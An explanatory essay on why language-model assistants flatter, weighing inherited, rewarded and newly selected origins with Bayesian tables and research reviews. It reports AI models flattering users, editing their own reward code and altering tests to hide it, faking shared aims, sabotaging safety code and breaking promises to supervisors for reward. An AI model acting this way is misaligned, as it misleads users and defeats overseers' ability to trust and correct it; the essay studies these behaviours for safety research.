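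Carlsmith asks at what level language models are supposed to be strange. A network's circuits surely work differently from a brain's, but safety depends on the behaviour of the whole system. He thinks misbehaving models have so far mostly pursued goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task. He still finds some of their written reasoning creepy, and considers it quite plausible that their motives would look alien if we understood them. He also complains that worried observers count strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy.

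Behaviors that few people show are better evidence than flattery that language models are strange. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares mention that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them, and that conversations between models can turn into gibberish.

### Does a human origin make flattery harmless?

Barnett and colleagues find it reassuring that these failures resemble human ones. They note that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to them. They call sycophancy and reward hacking concerning and count them among the most plausible future risks, but they don't think such behaviour points towards catastrophe.

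The fact that models and people both flatter doesn't show that they are morally similar. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, Yudkowsky and Soares remark that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. A model could likewise copy a friend's compliments without whatever makes the friend stop. If you tell a friend that you have been chosen to save the universe, the friend will at some point worry, stop agreeing and call your family. A model that predicted friends well would predict the worry too. If a finished assistant keeps up the praise and shows no such worry, it may have learned from people who never worry, or training may have strengthened the praise but not the worry.

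Human motives can also be dangerous in a very powerful agent. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay called alien preferences a red herring, because a single superintelligent person would probably have selfish preferences that others don't share, which would be risky enough. Carlsmith agrees that humanlike motives with small flaws could be disastrous in an AI that pursued long-term goals with extreme force, but he doesn't think developers need to build such a system. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power could have fairly odd motives and still be safe to use. The more immediate concern with today's assistants is that a popular one can flatter hundreds of millions of users, whereas a person who flatters might mislead a few friends.

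### A calculation with three origins

Bayes' rule makes it easier to see which observations help tell the possible origins of flattery apart. It multiplies the starting probability of each origin by the chance of seeing the evidence if that origin were the true one, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to 100%. The numbers in the table are invented, and the calculation assumes that one behaviour in one model has a single origin, although real flattery can have several. Each row starts with the probabilities calculated in the row above.

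| Evidence | Chance of seeing it (inherited, habit, drive) | Inherited flattery | Rewarded habit | Newly selected drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The assistant flatters | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The base model didn't flatter, and later checkpoints do | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 | 8% | 46% | 46% |
| The assistant seeks approval by means that nobody rewarded | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 2% | 14% | 84% |

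More examples of flattery would not change the second row, because all three origins (inheritance, habit and drive) predict flattery equally well. They also all predict that the flattery will look human. Inherited flattery looks human because people wrote the text, and a habit or a drive would look human because it developed by pleasing human raters. Barnett and colleagues are right that the behaviour is humanlike, but this does little to show that people are its only source.

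The last row describes a hypothetical test result, which existing models may or may not produce. If a researcher looked for new means and found none, the chances would be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The final probabilities would then be 10%, 62% and 28%, so a drive would be less likely but far from ruled out.

The base model matters even when the assistant proves resourceful, because resourcefulness alone hardly distinguishes a drive that training created from one that the model copied from novels. A model that imitates courtiers may change tactics as a courtier would, so perhaps the chance of seeing new means under inherited flattery should be 0.5 instead of 0.1. With that value and no information about the base model, the probabilities would be 42% for inherited flattery, 8% for a habit and 50% for a drive. Including the base model's lack of flattery changes them to 11%, 13% and 77%.

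The third row also assumes that imitation happens in pretraining. If the assistant could have learned to flatter by copying an older assistant's replies in SFT, imitation predicts late flattery nearly as well as reward does. Raising the chance of late flattery under imitation from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the row to 29%, 35% and 35%, close to the starting probabilities.

### Inferences that fail when the origins are merged

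Treating a habit as a drive makes the comparison with evolution look far stronger than it is. After the third row, the probability that training created the flattery is 92%. Someone who calls anything training creates a drive would therefore report a 92% chance that the model has one, which is twice the correct figure. Yudkowsky and Soares take this step when they infer a "drive or impulse" like the squirrel's from training that rewarded flattery.

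The opposite mistake is to treat all human-looking flattery as inherited and conclude that training had no effect. In the earlier example, overpraise rose from 30 poems in 100 to 70. The existence of human flatterers explains why the model could flatter at all, but not why it overpraised 40 more poems.

People also misread attempts to fix the problem. GPT-5's lower rate of sycophancy doesn't show whether flattery is a copied manner, a habit or a drive, because we would expect training against any of these to reduce it. If Yudkowsky and Soares's account makes it likely that flattery will persist, then a decline should count at least slightly against the account, so both outcomes can't support it. They write that they would not be surprised to see the problem mostly solved, and statements like this lead Barnett and colleagues to call the theory unfalsifiable. A fairer reading is that the theory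 mainly concerns much more capable systems, in which case neither the persistence of flattery in 2025 nor its decline is much evidence for or against it.

The remedy also depends on the origin of the flattery. If flattery is a habit that training rewarded, Pope's advice not to reward bad actions would work. If it is inherited, that advice would leave it at the base model's level, because reward was not sustaining it, and a developer would have to reward frankness to reduce it further. If it comes from a drive for approval, removing the reward for compliments would stop the compliments, but the model would still seek approval.

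The hardest mistake to notice is combining evidence about different behaviours. Suppose one study finds that a base model never gives up a correct answer when a user objects, although the finished assistant often does. Another finds that a second assistant wins approval in unexpected ways after a user bans compliments. Multiplying the two results as in the table would give an 84% chance of a newly selected drive. That figure would be unjustified, because the first result is about capitulation in one model and the second is about praise in another, whose base model may have learned to win approval during pretraining.

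## How would each kind of flattery behave in situations unlike training?

An assistant that calls mediocre poems brilliant will eventually face a situation unlike any in its training, which researchers call out-of-distribution. For example, a magazine might ask it to screen a thousand anonymous submissions, or a user might tell it that each compliment will lower its score. The assistant's behavior in these situations should depend on why it praised poems during training.

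### What each origin predicts

Inherited flattery should vary with the character the model is playing and the setting. People praise a poem to the poet's face and are blunter in an anonymous report, so a model that learned from them should change its tone in the same way and rarely flatter more than people would. If training rewarded flattery as a habit, it should appear when a new request shares cues with the training examples, even if those cues have nothing to do with whether praise makes sense. A model with a newly selected drive for approval should still seek approval in new situations, but change how it does so.

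| New situation | Inherited flattery | Rewarded habit | Newly selected drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant screens anonymous poems for a strict editor | Frank, like most screeners | Praise, if the request looks like those in training | Severity, because this editor likes it |
| The user pastes a shopping list set out like verse | No praise | Possibly praise for the list | Praise only if the user would enjoy it |
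| The user marks down every compliment | Fewer compliments, as from a tactful person | Compliments as before, or close synonyms | Other ways to please, such as taking the user's side |
| Nobody will read or rate the reply | Frank, as in a private diary | Praise as usual | No reason to praise |

Only some of these situations can help distinguish inherited flattery from a newly selected drive. If the model gives the strict editor a severe report, either origin could explain it. A model can also copy a courtier's tactics from novels, so the third situation is informative only if the researcher also tests the base model.

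Training can also change what a model believes instead of what it wants. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a model that loses reward because it won't write the value a test expects directly into its program. The model might come to want such shortcuts, or it might conclude that developers want them. An assistant rewarded for praising users might likewise conclude that users want praise. It would stop praising a user who convinced it otherwise, and an observer could mistake this for inherited tact.

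### Habits that misfire

When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes these errors to the way developers assemble post-training data. Each dataset teaches one behaviour, but its examples also share accidental features, such as formal vocabulary or a certain form of question, and the model can learn to respond to those features.

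To find more such failures, the researchers built a program that writes prompts from combinations of features, keeps the combinations that draw the worst replies, and repeats. Of the final 75 prompts for each model, 52% drew an unwarranted contradiction from Haiku 4.5, 9% from Opus 4.5 and 85% from Tülu 3. Because the program searched for failures, these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But the failures didn't depend much on exact wording, since the rates fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the prompts 20 times and sampled 100 replies to each version.

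These misfires make it plausible that a flattering habit could fire at the wrong moment, but they don't show that one does, because they are contradictions rather than compliments. Marks and colleagues offer another explanation for the same kind of arithmetic mistake. The network may have learned that the Assistant is knowledgeable and also that it says "No" to simple yes-or-no sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and it then fails to combine the two into one believable character. That could be right, though almost any inconsistent reply could be explained this way.

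A cue can also switch a strategy on and off. During training, Khalifa and colleagues added a line to the prompts in their arithmetic game saying that the test would pass perfectly if the model made no errors. Two models learned to cheat on nearly every problem, but they almost stopped cheating once the researchers removed the line.

### Characters and selection

In Marks and colleagues' persona account, a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what a training example will teach, they ask what sort of character would give the example's reply to its request. On this account, training makes the Assistant more like that character everywhere. If raters reward the Assistant for calling a weak poem "brilliant", it might become more like a kind friend or more like someone who lies to be liked.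 Both would praise the next poem, but the second might also lie about having tested a program.

Some of the evidence for this account concerns flattery directly. Marks and colleagues cite Templeton and others, who found a component of a Claude model that was active on text in which people behave sycophantically. Artificially activating it made the Assistant sycophantic too. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful professionals. Emotional conversations moved the models away from the Assistant end of this direction, which might help explain why some assistants become effusive late in an intense chat.

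But post-training can also change what a model writes for characters other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. When the model continued the user's message, it chose the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Its base model mostly gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences may have carried over to other characters, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

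They also describe how training could create a drive that no character has. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The network might learn a simple mechanism, which they call a router, that predicts which character would engage this user and then plays that character. It might play a gushing friend for one user and a stern mentor for another. Neither character would have to want engagement, and every reply would look human, but the system as a whole would act to increase it. A simple router probably wouldn't work far outside its training, and it could choose only among characters the network can play, so this kind of drive would find only a limited range of new routes to approval.

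The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed, starts with what training rewards. It traces the causes of reward in a diagram. For a flattering assistant, a simplified version would be:

praise → the user's approval → reward → influence over the finished model.

A habit of praising, a wish for approval and a wish for reward all produce praise in training, so any of them can gain influence. They lead to different behaviour when praise, approval and reward no longer go together. If a developer openly offers a high score for a reply that the user will hate, a reward-seeker accepts and an approval-seeker refuses. A model that wants to keep its influence after release might also refuse, because accepting would show the developer a tendency worth removing. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training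 can lead to radically different outcomes after release.

Several motives can earn the same reward. Under this account, which of them develops also depends on how easily training can produce each one. Reward-seeking is simpler, but a habit is quicker to carry out because the network doesn't have to work out what will be rewarded. A language model may end up with different motives in different settings, such as approval-seeking in chats and something else in programming tasks. Developers' tests also affect which motives remain. If a company keeps retraining a model until it stops flattering in tests, it may get a frank assistant, or one that is frank only when a conversation looks like a test.

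These accounts are compatible, since selection can work on the characters a network learned from text. Their proponents disagree about how far selection can move a model away from those characters. *The behavioral selection model* predicts that imitation will matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues think that is possible, but they didn't find the persona account any less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* points out that even if the persona account is correct, training text contains no examples of superintelligent AI, so a network would have to guess how such a character behaves. Similarly, a model that could persuade people far better than any human flatterer would have no example to follow in deciding when to stop.

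### Imitation and the search for results

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes more sharply between learning from people and learning from reward. He describes two ways a system can do impressive things. It can predict what a skilled person would do and then do that, or it can have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes calls the second approach consequentialism.

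An assistant that imitates people would flatter roughly as they do and be about as ruthless as they are. A consequentialist that wanted approval would flatter only until it found something more effective. In Byrnes's view, a consequentialist is ruthless by default because it uses whatever works. If its goal were "it's good if the human is happy", it would try to make the human happy by any means, which could include drugging them. Most people aren't like this, even though their brains also learn from reward, because evolution gave them social instincts.

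Byrnes thinks today's language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, as *Foom & Doom 2* also claims, and so doesn't expect them to be ruthless. Byrnes's warning is about later systems. Humanity invented language, science and industry without examples to copy, and Byrnes thinks an AI that could do the same would have to judge its new ideas by their results. As it learned more, the influence of human text would fade.

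One commenter replied that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language-model training, and that a model built on human imitation might pursue results with humanlike goals. The commenter also argued that a really good imitator of people would invent things, as people do. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a subject, but can't imitate the learning itself well enough to master a subject missing from the training data.

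The commenter's first point applies to today's flattery because reinforcement learning on a language model starts from what the model learned from human text, so the result may not fit neatly into either of Byrnes's categories. The part of this dispute about invention has little bearing on today's flattery.

### How narrow training spreads

Experiments on harmful behaviour give the clearest evidence about how a trained behaviour generalises. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance expressing a wish to harm or dominate people. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

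The persona account explains this as an inference about character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network initially assigns a 95% probability to the Assistant being conscientious, 4% to it being careless and 1% to it being malicious. Suppose these characters would answer an ordinary request with insecure code 1%, 20% and 50% of the time. After one insecure answer, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities to 42%, 36% and 22%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three characters would write it about equally often, so the answer would barely change the probabilities. Models trained on examples with such a request did not become broadly misaligned.

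Taken literally, the calculation overstates the effect of training. It implies that a dozen insecure answers would make the malicious character practically certain, but training on 6,000 of them produced misaligned answers to only about a fifth of the selected questions. Training moves a model towards a new character without fully replacing the old one.

Later work found links between these failures and the base model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with fine-tuned ones question by question. On the two larger question sets, the average correlation between the two models' harmlessness scores was about 0.30, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation. The models' internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50%. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human-written answers to chemistry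 questions from an online forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused some misalignment, but the downvoted ones caused more.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward alone in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious people. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

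They then repeated the training with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated nearly every time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare the two kinds of training to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

The reward and the cheating were nearly the same in both runs, so neither can explain why the misbehaviour spread in one and mostly not in the other. The runs differed in what cheating meant. The model had learned from human text that people who cheat against instructions are often dishonest in other ways, so rewarding it for cheating also brought out other dishonest behaviour. A behaviour that reward selects can therefore generalise according to associations the model learned from human text.

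Part of the result may have a less reassuring explanation. The prompt may have served as a cue, so that the model learned to misbehave when it was present, and the tests missed this because they left the prompt out. Khalifa and colleagues' models showed this pattern with cheating itself. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until a trigger appears in the context. Attempts to repeat the result have also produced different findings. Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat, but they cite Golechha and colleagues, who saw no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

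Jose and Stastny also tried to change what cheating meant to the model before training began, using documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model seemed convinced, since it spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its runs scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than those of cheating models that hadn't read the documents (0.25 to 0.36). When the documents instead tied cheating to unrelated ethical views, the cheating models did adopt those views, so adding a new association was apparently easier than removing an old one.

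If the same holds for flattery, its effects elsewhere will depend on what rewarded praise implies about the Assistant. Training on praise that implies kindness might make the model warmer in other situations, while praise that implies deceit might make it more dishonest. Telling a model in training that a user has asked for encouragement might then limit the damage. However, these experiments rewarded insecure code and cheating, which have much worse associations in human writing than a kind word about a poem.

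### Does training against flattery carry over?

If flattery comes from the Assistant's character, training against it in one area should reduce it in others, because the character changes. If it is a collection of habits, each may need its own correction. If it comes from a drive for approval, training could reduce flattery where it is penalised and increase it elsewhere.

We can't decide between these from GPT-5's lower overall rate of sycophancy, because a single average doesn't show which kinds of flattery fell. GPT-5 praised users less, but *ChatGPT-5 hasn't fully fixed its most concerning problem*, a Washington Post column, cites one early study which found that it also encouraged them less often to talk to friends, family or professionals. We would expect this if a model gave up compliments and kept users close in another way, but it would also happen if the two behaviours were unrelated.

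Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) identified about 38,000 requests for guidance in a million conversations and checked the replies for sycophancy with an automatic classifier. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. At those rates, the extra pushback would raise the sycophancy rate for relationship conversations by only about half a percentage point, so most of the excess must come from something else about relationship advice, such as hearing only one side of a quarrel.

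Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations that imitated the ways users push back, and another copy of Claude graded the trained model's replies. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved across the other areas of guidance, as the character explanation predicts. But Anthropic changed many things between the two models and doesn't claim that this training caused the improvement. Anthropic also tested both models on conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and a new model can do better on these partly because it fails on different conversations.

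Training seems to carry over between subjects when the form of flattery stays the same. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trained models on science, reasoning and other questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer, then tested them on MMLU, a separate collection of exam questions.

Carrying over from one form of flattery to another looks harder. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), researchers removed a small part of Llama 3.1 8B's network to reduce one kind of sycophancy, then checked whether other kinds fell too. They compared this with telling the model not to be sycophantic and with steering its internal activity. Lower scores are better:

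| Measure | Original model | Part removed | Told to reflect before agreeing | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive bias in comments on users' work | 49.4 | 49.9 | 25.3 | 45.7 |
| Validation of the user | 88 | 83 | 92 | 81 |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 97 | 96 | 95 | 98 |

The removal barely changed the comments, and nothing had much effect on whether the model accepted the user's framing. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found a similar separation in multi-turn conversations, where steering a model away from sycophantic agreement left its praise unchanged. These results fit separate habits or inherited patterns better than a single drive behind all flattery. But they are weak evidence against a drive, because the researchers may have blocked one way it is expressed without changing the drive itself, although no other form of flattery clearly increased to compensate.

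Instructions have broader effects, some of them unwelcome. *FIGS* tested eight assistants in longer conversations, and their failure rates for sycophancy ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A prompt telling the assistants to be factual reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them significantly worse at giving users the validation they deserved. About half of these new failures were severe. The prompt may have moved the assistants towards a colder character that is both less flattering and less kind. Nearly all the sycophantic failures (94%) came after the first reply, so developers who train and test on single replies could miss most of the problem.

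### Has any model sought approval in a way nobody rewarded?

The oldest experiment that comes close to testing this is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first rewarded a Claude model for flattering users by agreeing with their politics, then for more serious gaming, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task kept out of training, in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also changed the tests to hide the edit. A model without the earlier training never did this in 100,000 trials.

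Nobody had rewarded that edit before, so the model had found a new way to get what it was already pursuing, which was reward rather than a user's approval. The training also included several steps between flattery and tampering, so the experiment doesn't show that flattery alone leads to tampering. Training the model to stop the earlier kinds of gaming made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

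Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested directly for the aim in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capability and left out safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the program that scores answers, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies had the same reward history, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from the documents.

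In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then face a task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues prefer to measure such differences in log-odds, because percentages can't move far near 0 or 100:

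late: ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 4.2

early: ln(0.40 / 0.60) − ln(0.24 / 0.76) ≈ 0.75.

The belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training and by about 2 early on. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. The documents changed its behavior by making it honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, as one would expect of a model that keeps the same goal but changes how it pursues it.

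The same thing happened with matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set users, leadership and the law against one another, the results changed much less during training. Redwood Research also supplied a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing tests. On one question of coding style, the difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for this version and 33 for the original, although the documents never mentioned the cheats it had learned. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 points to 15.

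This is good evidence that reward can strengthen a flexible aim, but it comes from one training run and a few altered models, mostly on short programming tasks. Without an o3 base model, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the aim was inherited. The aim also differs from the one that would explain flattery. A model that aims for a high score from a program has no reason to please the user unless the program rewards that, and these checkpoints often put the grader's criteria ahead of what users wanted.

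No published experiment appears to show an assistant winning users' approval by means that training had never rewarded. Højmark and colleagues' method might detect this, but it was least reliable on this question. When they trained one model to please users, the method showed it slightly favouring the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They think the training hadn't fully worked, since the original model already favoured the grader. Some models also recognised tests of this kind when the prompt stated the preferences openly. One reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that.
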